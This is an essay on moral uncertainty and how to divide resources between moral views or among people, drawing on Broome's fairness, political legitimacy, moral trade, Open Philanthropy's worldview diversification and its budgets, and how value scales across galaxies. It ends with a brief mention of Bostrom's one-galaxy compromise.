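When trustees average their credences and split a fund accordingly, they act like one uncertain agent. They could instead give each trustee an equal part of the fund to spend as she sees fit. Either way, some money goes to A's use and some to B's, so people can easily confuse an argument for one procedure with an argument for the other. But trustees are people and, unlike theories, can have claims, give or withhold consent, and fight back.

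### Claims and credences

The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are. He uses "claim" to mean a duty owed to the person herself, not just any reason for her to get something. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, give the example of Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. If he gives 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio, he repays half of each debt, which seems fair.

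Credence in a claim is different from the strength of the claim, whether the claim belongs to a person or a theory. Suppose Romeo owes 40 to only one of the two men, and is 60% sure that it is Abram. If he divides the money by his credences, giving Abram 24 and the other man 16, he underpays his creditor and gives the rest to someone he owes nothing.

A claim's strength usually comes from something that happened between people. In another of Wintein and Heilmann's examples, Anna spent one day a week on a joint project, Beta spent three, and the result is worth 20. Beta's claim is three times as strong, so she should get 15. Her share wouldn't grow if she became more confident in her moral views. Similarly, if 100 people have equally strong claims to 100 units, someone with a credence of 0.51 in theory A should get as much as someone who is certain of it.

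People also keep their claims to resources when they change their minds. If one of the 100 stops believing theory B, she still has her unit and spends it differently. But when J, the banker, stops believing B, she no longer sets aside a share of her money for it, and she has taken nothing from anyone. The people who would have benefited from B's share may lose out, but the theories already differ on how much we owe them.

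Philosophers call the underlying idea the separateness of persons. It can make sense for someone to accept pain now for her own later benefit, but if the benefit goes to someone else, nothing compensates her for the pain. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores this difference, because it takes a way of choosing that suits one person and applies it to a whole society. The objection has much less force against an agent who uses MEC to settle her own doubts, because the possible loss on theory B and the possible gain on theory A are both part of her own assessment. If she used the same method to spend other people's resources, she would be taking them for purposes that some of the owners reject.

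Broome's principle doesn't determine how much people should get in total. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller (2017) points out that fairness in Broome's sense concerns only how people fare relative to one another, so people with equal claims are treated fairly even if nobody gets anything. Throwing away all 100 units would satisfy the principle. Wintein and Heilmann therefore add a requirement to satisfy claims as fully as possible.

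### Does an uncertain agent have parts?

Defenders of the bargaining and ownership models think that an uncertain agent is enough like a group for some of this to carry over. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022), the early sketch of the approach from the Happier Lives Institute, starts with two friends choosing a restaurant. One wants Italian food and the other wants Indian, so they might compromise on Mexican, take turns, or eat separately. Plant suggests that we settle moral doubts the same way, and objects that MEC lets one small part of a person "bully" the rest if it cares enough.

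Kaczmarek and colleagues use the flooding mine in a similar way. They ask what the philosophers Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan, who hold the two theories about giraffes and canaries, would do if they were really at the mine.

This is a useful way to find compromises, but it doesn't show that the parts have any standing. Bullying needs a victim, such as a friend who spends years eating meals she dislikes because the other friend always chooses the restaurant. When J follows the theory with more at stake, there is no such victim inside her, because having a credence of 0.4 in theory B is different from having a part that is certain of it.

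Some people do feel divided, though. Someone who grew up in a strict religion and now mostly disbelieves it might feel that acting entirely on her new views would betray part of herself. That could be a good reason to compromise, but it concerns her own integrity, and its strength depends on how attached she is to the old view. Another person could have the same credence in that religion after reading a book about it and feel no such pull.

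### One hundred people

Suppose 60 people have a credence of 0.9 in theory A and 0.1 in theory B, while another 40 have the reverse. Each person has an equal claim to one of the 100 units, and the values are the same as in the running example. The group's average credence in A is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.58.

If the group acts as a single agent with that credence and follows MEC, it gives everything to A's use. If each person takes one unit and follows MEC, A's use gets 60 units and B's gets 40. If each person splits her own unit by credence, A's use gets (60 × 0.9) + (40 × 0.1) = 58 units. In the last column of the table, the 60 people who favour A have a credence of only 0.55 in it, while the 40 who favour B have a credence of 0.95 in B.

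| Procedure | Units to A / B, original credences | Units to A / B, changed credences |
|---|---|---|
| Average the credences, then follow MEC | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Equal shares, each spent by MEC | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Equal shares, each split by credence | 58 / 42 | 35 / 65 |

In the original example, the last two procedures give almost the same answer, which may be why people confuse them. But the 60/40 result depends on how many people favour each theory, while the 58/42 result depends on how confident they are. With the changed credences, the procedures differ even on which use should get more.

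Most of the individual hedging in the original example also has no effect on the totals. Each of the 40 gives a tenth of a unit to A's use, and 40 of the 60 each give a tenth of a unit to B's use, so their hedges cancel out. Only the hedging of the other 20 changes the totals, by moving two units.

Averaging makes the most sense if people treat one another's opinions as evidence. If all 100 thought the others were equally good judges, each might adopt the average credence of 0.58. All of them would then favour A's use under MEC, and nobody would object to giving it all the resources. The case for 60/40 therefore depends on people still disagreeing after hearing one another out. An institution that averages credences without persuading anyone can't claim this agreement. It also has to decide whose beliefs to include, a question Barrett and Schmidt leave open in *Moral Uncertainty and Public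 Justification* (2024).

### Legitimacy

To spend all 100 units on A's use, someone must persuade the 40 or override them. Peter (2012), in *Epistemic Foundations of Political Liberalism*, describes political liberalism's core claim as being that political institutions are legitimate only if people can justify them to everyone subject to them. Barrett and Schmidt discuss a strict version, on which governments may not enforce a law that even one reasonable person rejects. Its defenders say that enforcing such laws is disrespectful or authoritarian, damages trust, and provokes resistance. These are reasons not to override the 40, but not reasons for J to split her money, since she can't disrespect a theory or provoke it.

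Legitimacy doesn't imply equal shares either, since the 60 might reasonably object to them. And if nothing could happen without unanimous agreement, the units might go unused, which is bad on both theories. Barrett and Schmidt point out more generally that if a government waits for everyone's agreement, it enforces fewer unjustified laws but also fails to enforce some justified ones. Many versions of the principle therefore require only that each person could live with a law.

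With such a low bar, legitimacy and hedging can lead to the same choice. In Barrett and Schmidt's example, two reasonable people think that having no law would be disastrous. One possible law is acceptable to both, and each of two others is great according to one person and disastrous according to the other. Only the acceptable law passes the test. A single legislator who follows MEC and has a credence of about 0.5 in each person's view would probably choose it too. But legitimacy and hedging agree here only because there is a good compromise, as in the Jackson cases. The linear 60/40 case has none, so the option MEC recommends would not meet the complaints of the 40.

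Barrett and Schmidt argue that even a government guided by MEC should usually look for laws that everyone can accept, because such acceptance matters in itself on some plausible theories and is bad in itself on none. They tentatively conclude that it should carry a lot of weight but can be overridden when the moral stakes are high. The argument seems sound, but it makes the standing of the 40 depend on the government's credence that they have any. People who believe in claims will object that the 40 should have a say however confident the government is.

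### Peace

People can also divide resources to avoid conflict, a reason J doesn't have. Suppose now that the 60 are certain of A and the 40 are certain of B. If they fight, they waste 20 units and the winners control the other 80. If the 60 have a 0.6 chance of winning, fighting has an expected value of 272 on A and 208 on B. Dividing the units 60/40 is worth 340 on A and 260 on B, so both sides should prefer it.

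Both sides should also prefer any other division that gives A's use between 43 and 73 units. If the 60 have better weapons and a 0.9 chance of winning, the range becomes 67 to 97 units, so they would do better by fighting than by accepting 60 units. The wish for peace is a reason to divide the resources, but according to each side's strength, which needn't match numbers, claims or credences.

A division that rests only on the balance of power can also be fragile, because each side has a reason to reopen it when that balance changes. Rawls contrasted a *modus vivendi*, which people keep because it serves their separate ends, with an agreement they keep for the right reasons. People who also think the others have a claim to their shares have a reason to keep the division even after the balance changes.

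### Trade and threats

People with separate shares can make deals. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

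The deal has a real disagreement point, which is what Victoria and Paul would do without it. Ord notes that moral uncertainty has no counterpart to this default. Victoria and Paul can also consent to the deal, check up on each other and walk away. If they didn't trust each other, they could each deposit money that they would lose by cheating. J can look for combinations of choices that are better on both her theories, as Ord's character Alex does when he decides to fly to Paris and offset twice the carbon. But nobody else can hold her to the combination she picks.

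Even with enforcement, Victoria needs to know that Paul wasn't about to give up meat anyway, and Ord thinks contract law can't establish this. Someone might even start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord expects the damage from such incentives to be limited, because people would withdraw their offers if making them did more harm than good.

That reply doesn't cover threats, because people can be threatened without having offered anything. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) imagines that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, he may wish she had never been there. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries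 out a threat. A modeller can stipulate that imaginary negotiators don't blackmail one another, but real people need laws against it, and Forethought isn't sure that all sides would agree to effective ones.

Unequal ownership is a further problem that credences don't have, since people can inherit or seize money and J's theories can't. Suppose that ten of the 40 people who favour B own seven units each, and the other 90 people share the remaining 30 equally. If everyone spends her own units on the theory she favours, B's use gets 80 units, though most people favour A. Trade from that starting point could make everyone better off by their own standards without making the shares any fairer.

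### Views that others find abhorrent

An uncertain agent can give a racist theory a credence close to zero, and proportional splitting then gives that theory almost no resources. Racism is harder to deal with when resources are divided among people, because a racist person has a claim to her unit whatever she believes.

Barrett and Schmidt suggest that it may be irrational to have a high credence in a deeply racist view. They also consider defining a reasonable objector as someone whose objection should make us think there is a significant chance that a law is wrong. On that definition, a government could ignore racist objections when it makes laws, but it wouldn't follow that it could confiscate a racist objector's income. A better answer is to limit what all people may do with their shares, so that the objector may spend hers on a house or a hobby but not on persecuting her neighbours.

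Someone then has to decide which uses to forbid. Forethought warns that a majority might ban activities that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values highly. Many people in the past found other people's religious worship abhorrent. So the power that protects people from a racist's plans could also stop a harmless minority from using its resources as it wishes. By contrast, an agent who assigns a low credence to a theory doesn't stop anyone else from acting on it.

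### Should someone who is certain still share?

A person who is certain of theory A has no doubts to hedge. On her theory, a 60/40 division is much worse than giving everything to A's use. Whether she should accept the division depends partly on the rest of theory A. If it includes a duty to respect other people's property, then under A she shouldn't take the other 40 units, even though they would do more good in A's use. Many people are similarly sure that their own charity is better than their neighbour's, and equally sure that they shouldn't steal from the neighbour to fund it.

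If theory A requires only doing as much good as possible, she still has reasons to share when fighting would be costly or when she will need the others' cooperation later, but not when she can safely take everything. Ord makes a related point about trade: if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it won't damage her reputation, most forms of consequentialism require her to break it. Her neighbours should therefore want enforcement, no matter how sincere she is.

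In that last case, political liberals would say that she has no right to the other 40 units. She will reply that this is just another moral theory, which she is certain is false. Any argument that could move her would probably have to make her less certain first. But her certainty doesn't cancel any claims the others may have, and they can resist her without sharing any of her views.

### Leaning towards neglected views

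An uncertain agent might also adjust her spending to what other people spend. Suppose others have put 900 units into A's use and 100 into B's, and she has 100 units and a credence of 0.6 in A. If she wants the total of 1,100 to match her credences, B's use should have 440, so she should give it all 100 of her units. Proportional splitting applies only to her own endowment, so it still tells her to split 60/40. Under MEC, other people's neglect of a use matters only when returns diminish.

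Correcting the total has some odd consequences. She has to decide whose spending to count, and it isn't clear why she should stop at her town, her country or the present day. If the past counts, what ancient Egyptians spent on temples could affect which charity she should support. She might also have to serve views she finds very implausible. If others had spent 100,000 units on A's and B's uses and nothing on C's, and her credence in C were 0.01, C would be due about 1,000 units of the total, which is ten times what she has.

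It also does little when everyone tries it. Each of the 60 people in the original example wants 90% of the total to go to A's use, and each of the 40 wants 90% to go to B's. Neither group can reach its target, so everyone gives her whole unit to the theory she favours, and the result is 60/40 again. If all 100 people had a credence of 0.58 in A, they could reach a 58/42 total without anyone splitting her unit, as long as they agreed on which 58 people would fund A's use.

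Whether a view's neglect is a reason to support it depends on why others neglect it. If they have considered it carefully and rejected it, that is some evidence against it, and the agent should perhaps lower her credence. But Forethought points out that past victims of discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting and organising, which chickens can't do. Dividing resources among people gives animals nothing unless someone who receives a share cares about them. An uncertain agent who takes animals' interests seriously can count those interests directly, and if others have left cheap ways to help animals untried, MEC may favour funding those first.

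## How has a large philanthropic funder divided money between worldviews?

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has had to choose between worldviews when deciding how to give away billions of dollars. For most of its history, nearly all of the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, so its position was closer to J's than to that of 100 people with separate claims.

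In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), the funder's co-founder Holden Karnofsky compared spending on people with spending on hens. The Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns to persuade companies to stop caging hens could spare more than 200 hens per dollar. If this makes two years of each hen's life 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. The campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of hen life matters as much as a year of human life, and 100 times as much if it matters 1% as much. If hens don't matter, the campaigns do no good. Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the true value of a year of hen life, relative to a year of human life, fell in the narrow range where the two uses of money would be about equally good.

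This looks like a reason to pick one worldview, and Karnofsky didn't appeal to risk aversion to avoid that conclusion. He wanted Open Philanthropy to be neutral about risk, because a funder that does no good suffers nothing comparable to an investor's bankruptcy.

### The reasons for diversifying

Karnofsky's case starts from deep uncertainty about morality, facts and method. He thought any of several worldviews might turn out to be the best guide to giving, because intelligent people had rejected each one despite knowing the arguments for it. Some people would focus on the far future even if there were a 99% chance that the arguments for doing so were wrong, because so much is at stake if they are right. Karnofsky doubted this reasoning and tended to think of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark of expected value".

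The case for splitting also depends on diminishing returns, which is an empirical claim. Karnofsky guessed that in a field like farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose one of ten worldviews looks five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 under each of the others, an even split does 14 units of good, compared with 10 from putting everything into the best one.

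That example supports splitting the money, but not evenly. If returns diminish at Karnofsky's rate at every scale, the funder does the most good, 15.7 units, by giving the leading worldview about 53% of the money and each of the others about 5%. An agent following MEC would accept this argument if she could compare the worldviews. Karnofsky wasn't sure that anyone could, and he conceded that the argument fails if one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better than the rest.

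His most distinctly moral reason doesn't depend on those comparisons. He imagined people with different values making an agreement before they knew how rich each would be. They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more than the others should put some money into everyone's favourite causes, until returns diminish sharply. Someone who became rich would lose about half the good she could have done by her own standards, but she would gain far more than that if someone else became rich. But nobody made this agreement and, as with J's theories, it isn't clear that ignoring it would wrong anyone.

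Karnofsky's other reasons are practical. Hiring staff and building expertise in several fields lets the funder expand quickly in any of them if its views change. It can also advise donors who broadly share its values but whose best guesses differ from its own. Staff can apply lessons from one field to another, and outsiders can more easily see what the funder cares about. With ten long shots instead of one, the funder has a better chance of learning whether its judgment is good. Variety also helps with morale and recruitment, though Karnofsky didn't think this would be enough reason by itself.

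These practical reasons don't determine how much a funder should spend in each field, and they apply mostly to large organisations. Karnofsky didn't think worldview diversification made sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for someone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

### A budget for each worldview

Karnofsky's 2018 update for Open Philanthropy proposed dividing the money into "buckets", each with its own standards for judging grants. The main worldviews were long-termist, near-termist and human-centric, and near-termist and animal-inclusive. Money in a long-termist bucket would go to whatever most improved civilisation's long-run prospects, while money in each near-termist bucket would go to grants with benefits over a shorter period.

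One reason for separate buckets was that the result of a single calculation can depend on its units. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it matters a millionth as much. In human units, a chicken is worth about 0.5% of a human on average, so a human is worth about 200 chickens. But in chicken units, a human is worth either 100 chickens or a million, which averages to about 500,000. The first calculation favours animal charities far more, although both use the same probabilities. Karnofsky found the human units more intuitive but had no clear principle for choosing them.

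The simplest option was to divide the money equally between worldviews, which he considered blunt and unprincipled. He preferred to take credences into account, and suggested basing each worldview's share on the probability that the funder would endorse it after extensive reflection. This is close to proportional splitting, but he also wanted to adjust the shares for the stakes. In his example, the funder has 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, but B's opportunities are 1,000 times as good if B is correct. MFT would give everything to A, and MEC with linear returns would give everything to B. Open Philanthropy expected to compromise by giving B more than 20% but less than all of the money.

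The shares could also change through what the update called fairness agreements. Suppose the long-termist and near-termist worldviews had bargained before anyone knew how large the risks to civilisation were. They might have agreed to give long-termist buckets more money if the risk of permanent collapse turned out to be above some level, and less if it was below another. The funder could now act as if they had made that deal. Unlike Lloyd's revised contracts, fairness agreements hold the worldviews to a deal that suited them before they knew the facts.

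It is hard to decide what the parties would have expected. A risk is "surprisingly" large only compared with some earlier estimate, and a funder can justify almost any allocation by its choice of estimate. Open Philanthropy said it was "quite unsettled" about how to identify such agreements.

A related principle favoured funding unusually good opportunities even when another option looked better. Suppose a funder with $100 million thinks campaigns for hens do as much good per dollar as five extra years of human life. GiveWell's top charities provide one extra year for $500, so the campaigns look 2,500 times as good. The funder then finds a neglected treatment for a rare disease that would provide 2 million years of human life for $1 million. The treatment is 1,000 times as good as GiveWell's top charities but less than half as good as the campaigns. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive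 case for funding it anyway. By the funder's own estimate, this would sacrifice the equivalent of 3 million years of human life, so the principle only makes sense if the funder doesn't fully trust the estimate.

The update also gave some tentative figures:

| Use | Expected allocation | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the long-term future | Probably more than 50% of all available capital | High stakes, unusually good opportunities, neglect by other funders |
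| "Straightforward charity", mainly GiveWell's recommendations | About 10% of all available capital | Showing a serious commitment to helping people, guarding against self-deception |
| Policy | At least $50 million a year | Keeping staff, expertise and links with other donors |
| Scientific research | At least $50 million a year | Keeping advisers, expertise and links with other donors |
| Near-term animal welfare | A significant amount, with no figure | The animal-inclusive worldview |

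These shares of money are not credences. Karnofsky was sceptical of the population ethics that best supports long-termism, but he still expected long-termist causes to get most of the money, largely because of the stakes. He thought there was an "easily over 10%" chance that he would come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today would imply. The 10% for straightforward charity was a minimum. He felt that less than 1% would be clearly too small and more than half clearly too large, at least if other opportunities seemed far better. The funders of Good Ventures were to make the final decision after staff had compared their preferred allocations.

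### How the funder sets budgets now

By 2025, one funder's doubts were no longer the only influence on the allocation. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the organisation's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), reported that other donors had provided about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. He wrote that these donors cared about different causes and that their money wasn't interchangeable. The spread of grants therefore reflected the leadership's own recommendations less than it used to.

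*The Story Behind Our New Name* gives this work with other donors as a reason Coefficient Giving changed its name, since many outsiders still equated the organisation with Good Ventures. When it announced the change, Coefficient Giving accepted that donors who choose particular funds might move the overall allocation away from what it would consider best. To that extent, the money is now divided among people with different values, and the shares depend partly on how much money each of them has.

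Where it does choose, Coefficient Giving relies heavily on comparing returns. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger described trying to equalise the good done by the last dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas", but acknowledged that some budget decisions still involve trade-offs between worldviews. The organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million, after staff concluded that progress in AI had made useful experiments easier and that researchers now lacked mainly money and talent. The increase reflected a judgment about opportunities and didn't require any change in moral credences.

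The reasoning behind GiveWell's share has changed, although the share itself has barely moved. In 2021, Open Philanthropy said it had roughly planned to give GiveWell's recommendations 10% of its eventual giving. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) puts their share at a little over 10% of expected giving for 2026. The main reason is now that this amount would roughly equalise returns between GiveWell's grants and the organisation's own grants in global health and wellbeing.

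Even that comparison involved a lot of judgment. When the two organisations assessed the same sample of Coefficient Giving's grants, Coefficient Giving's estimates of their value were about three times GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving then gave both sets of views equal weight and made a further correction for how much of the benefit came through health. After these changes, it rated GiveWell's grants 44% more favourably than before. Both organisations were trying to measure benefits to human health and income. Comparisons between humans and chickens, or between this century and the far future, should be much less reliable.

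Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the global health and wellbeing work, disagreed about whether worldview diversification was a further reason to support GiveWell. Berger saw some extra value in GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants, while Reid thought the comparison of returns already captured their benefits. In 2018, straightforward charity had a guaranteed minimum, but by 2025 diversification was a modest extra consideration that Berger accepted and Reid did not.

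Seven months later, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It called this a one-off surge. It expected much more philanthropic money in future, and thought that advanced AI might make the world so much richer that people would need less aid. It also halved the standard for its global health and wellbeing grants, so a dollar now has to do as much good as giving $1,000, rather than $2,000, to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

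If nothing else in the 2026 budget had changed, the increase would have raised GiveWell's share from just over 10% to about 40%. But in a forum discussion started by Eric Dalva, one user quoted Moskovitz as saying that they were "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories". Another said that the organisation no longer publishes a full overview of its grants, which makes it hard for outsiders to work out the current shares.

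The organisation also has fewer people studying the underlying questions. The former head of its team for setting priorities among global catastrophic risks confirmed in a forum reply that the team had closed in 2025. A separate team hadn't worked well because specialists in each programme knew more about their own areas. A team that investigated worldviews also wound down that year as its members left for other jobs. Without dedicated research, it would be harder to follow the 2018 update's suggestion of basing shares on what the funder would believe after extensive reflection.

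### Should animals get most of the near-term money?

Sempere objected that fixed budgets can leave every cause worse off. In 2023, Ariel Simnegar argued that Open Philanthropy should give most of its near-term funding to animal welfare, which had received an average of 17% of it each year. Simnegar cited research that Open Philanthropy had itself commissioned from the organisation Rethink Priorities on how much animals' welfare matters compared with humans'. On Simnegar's reading, the results implied that the average campaign for cage-free hens was about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities.

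Simnegar argued that this conclusion would hold even if pleasure and pain made up only 1% of what matters, or if a unit of human welfare counted 100 times as much as the same amount of animal welfare simply because it was human. It would also hold if further campaigns were only a tenth as effective as the average. Rejecting it would require a more extreme view, or several such views that together discounted the benefits to animals about a thousandfold. Simnegar asked the funder to say which of these views it held, if any. He proposed that it increase animal funding gradually over several years, and did not ask it to abandon human causes.

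This dispute is partly about how to count worldviews. The funder's 2018 framework treated the human-centric and animal-inclusive views as separate, so each could have its own budget no matter how large the gap between them. But Simnegar noted that the funder had concentrated money within another worldview. In three of the previous years, most of its long-termist funding had gone to AI risk, even though thoughtful people disagreed about that cause too.

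Emily Oehlsen, who led the global health and wellbeing grants at the time, replied that the funder mostly equalised returns within its human work and within its animal work. It divided money between the two using something more like worldview diversification, and wasn't sure whether it should equalise returns across them. It estimated that the gap between the last human-centred grant and the last animal grant was less than tenfold, which was within the margin of error. It had already funded many of the strongest campaigns, so the next grant was only about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis Simnegar used. It also used lower moral weights for animals and a narrower range between their best and worst experiences.

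These answers weaken the claim of a thousandfold gap, but a much smaller gap could still justify a large change. Suppose that the last dollar spent on animals does three times as much good as the last dollar spent on humans, and that returns to both diminish at Karnofsky's rough rate. To equalise returns, the funder would have to raise animal welfare's share from 17% to about half, or to about 85% if the gap were tenfold. The share would be lower if animal charities ran out of good projects faster than Karnofsky's rate implies. Much therefore depends on whether the funder should equalise returns, which Oehlsen left open. In 2026, Coefficient Giving argued that holding its grants and GiveWell's to different standards would waste impact. The same argument would apply to animals if the funder accepted a common scale for human and animal welfare. The most principled defence of separate budgets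 would be to deny that such a scale exists.

Carl Shulman made a deeper objection to the moral weights in the same discussion. He thought that Rethink Priorities had largely determined the result by fixing the value of human welfare and averaging the possible values of animal welfare relative to it. This is the problem of units from the 2018 update. In his example, there is a 1% chance that welfare scales with the amount of computation in a brain. If a fruit fly's value is fixed, even that small chance makes an elephant's expected value enormous. If the elephant's value is fixed instead, it makes almost no difference.

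Researchers from Rethink Priorities replied that a larger brain could also mean less intense pain, because a more intelligent animal might need less pain to learn from danger. They agreed to reconsider the problem, but wanted a method that didn't let the most extreme hypothesis about human superiority determine the answer. This resembles the dispute about fanaticism, where the concern is that the theory with the highest stakes will determine the decision.

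Shulman still favoured animal welfare over the funder's other global health and wellbeing grants at the margin, because so few other donors support it. Simnegar's 2024 follow-up, *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, notes that most of the commenters who criticised the original argument agreed that animal welfare was the better choice at the margin. One of them, who preferred to weigh animals by their number of neurons, still found animal charities about ten times as cost-effective as human ones. This agreement is a good reason to give the next dollar to animals, but it doesn't show how much more to give before the advantage disappears.

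## Do the reasons for splitting hold for a whole civilisation's resources?

Karnofsky's reasons for diversifying suit a foundation that is one of many and can change its budget every year. But a civilisation deciding how to use everything it can ever reach is the only funder, and it may not be able to change its decision later.

Several of the practical reasons then lose most of their force. A civilisation has no other donors to advise and no outsiders to impress or recruit. It also can't find out from results which moral theory is true, and after a permanent division it couldn't act on what it learned. It still has a reason to keep several moral traditions alive in case it changes its mind, but scholars and archives could do that with far less than two-fifths of all the galaxies.

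By contrast, the absence of other funders strengthens the argument from diminishing returns. That argument supports dividing total spending among uses, and a civilisation's spending is the total. If a civilisation neglects a use, nobody else will fund even the best opportunities there.

Karnofsky's imagined agreement to support one another's causes is also a stronger reason for splitting when a whole civilisation's resources are at stake. Nobody had made that agreement, but people could make it before anyone settles other star systems. In *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) add that people today don't know what they would value after long reflection, which might make them more willing to commit to a widely endorsed way of reflecting.

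Whether the permanence of the choice is a reason for caution depends on the agent's decision rule and attitude to risk. For a risk-neutral agent who follows MEC, permanence multiplies the stakes on every theory and leaves the division unchanged. Aversion to risk about the world's total value gave an ordinary donor almost no reason to split. A civilisation's choice changes that total far more, so risk aversion might justify splitting here. Whether it does depends partly on the size of the universe.

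### Do returns diminish across galaxies?

Under Karnofsky's rough rule that ten times the money does twice the good, 20 billion galaxies would do only about 1,260 times as much good as one. But a foundation's returns diminish because it runs out of capable staff and cheap projects, whereas a civilisation could build in a second galaxy whatever it had built in the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that practical returns are roughly constant at very large scales, where the universe looks much the same everywhere. Returns would then diminish only if a second copy of the same thing matters less than the first, and whether it does is a moral question.

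The essay *No Easy Eutopia* sorts moral views by how they think value grows with resources. On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources can produce twice the value. The essay estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that used only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. On linear views, it also matters a great deal how people use the resources. If the best arrangement of matter is far better than almost any other, even a universe full of free and happy people could fall far short of the best possible outcome.

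On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling as resources increase. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, perhaps surprisingly, most bounded views would not leave their holders content with a small share. Suppose the ceiling applies to the value of the universe as a whole. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that everything descended from Earth makes only a tiny difference to the total. Over a tiny range, a smooth curve is close to a straight line. A civilisation with 20 billion galaxies would therefore be in the same position as the ordinary donor, and aversion to risk about the total would give it almost no reason to split.

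A low ceiling on the difference humanity makes would avoid this, but then it matters how the view combines good and bad. Some views apply the ceiling to good and bad separately. If one star system's worth of good gets at least halfway to the ceiling, one star system's worth of bad can take away at least half of everything achievable. With about 10²² stars within reach, people with such a view would need to prevent almost every bad thing anywhere. Other views subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. A small share of the resources can satisfy these views, but they oddly imply that a universe with a million galaxies of misery, exactly offset by happiness elsewhere, would go from worthless to mostly great if someone added one good star system.

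Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that satiable views, on which limited resources achieve nearly everything that matters, are a narrow and not very plausible group. But they consider only views that rank all possible futures consistently enough to give each a number, and many people's values probably don't do that. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who needs only her own "neck of the woods" to be as she wants, as long as the rest of the future avoids anything morally repugnant. Her values are satiable even if philosophers find them implausible, and a civilisation unsure which values are right should probably give values like hers some credence.

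### What does a satiable view cost?

Suppose a civilisation has a credence of 0.6 in a satiable view and 0.4 in a linear one, and that each view places no value on the other's use of resources. On the satiable view, using *s* star systems well has a value of

*s*/(*s* + 1)

One star system therefore provides half of the maximum value on the satiable view, and 99 provide 99%. Splitting in proportion to credence is about as wasteful here as it could be, because it gives this view 6 × 10²¹ star systems. If the view kept only 99 of them, the total on the satiable view would fall by 1% of its maximum, while the total on the linear view would rise from 40% of its maximum to almost 100%.

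MEC avoids the waste, but its allocation depends on how the agent compares the stakes between the two views. If the best possible future matters equally on both views, MEC sets aside about 120 billion star systems for the satiable view, roughly a quarter of an average galaxy. If instead the first small amount of resources matters equally on both views, MEC sets aside about a fifth of one star system, which achieves only 18% of the maximum on the satiable view. If the credences were then reversed, it would set aside nothing. So a view can need very few resources and still get none under MEC, because on the linear view each additional star matters as much as the first. A trading model that starts from proportional shares rules this out.

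Moorhouse and MacAskill find that comparisons matter just as much when people choose between whole futures. They imagine someone who divides her credence equally among three utilitarian views. Value is unbounded on one, bounded above and below on another, and bounded only above on the last. On every view, they set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. They consider a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, without war or environmental destruction. It is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others, for an average of about 0.53.

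She must choose between two gambles:

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the first two views and −10,000 on the third. The safer option then has an expected value of about 0.53, and the ambitious one about −333.

But she doesn't have to assume that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that assumption has an absurd consequence. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the assumption were right, anyone who heard the news should have cut the weight they gave the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it was.

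They find two other methods more plausible. One equalises how much value varies across possible futures, and rates the safer gamble only slightly above the ambitious one. The other uses something on which a pair of views agree, such as how bad suffering is, as the common unit, and strongly favours the ambitious gamble. With both methods, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones, so the unbounded view has more influence over choices between good futures.

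They also mention the possible reply that, on an unbounded view, even more could be at stake if the universe turned out to allow far more value than it seems to. An agent could give that view most of the influence in those cases and very little if the universe is as it seems.

Unlike galaxies, a risk of extinction is not divisible between two moral views. The dispute about how to compare the views is therefore hardest to avoid when the stakes are indivisible in this way. When resources are divisible, a split can often provide nearly all that matters on each view, so the exact exchange rate between them matters less.

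### One galaxy for ordinary values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an early compromise of this kind in *Superintelligence* (quoted in Haggstrom 2014). He was considering a superintelligent AI that turns all matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which would probably kill everyone. He suggested keeping one galaxy, say the Milky Way, for human needs and using the other hundred billion to maximise pleasure.

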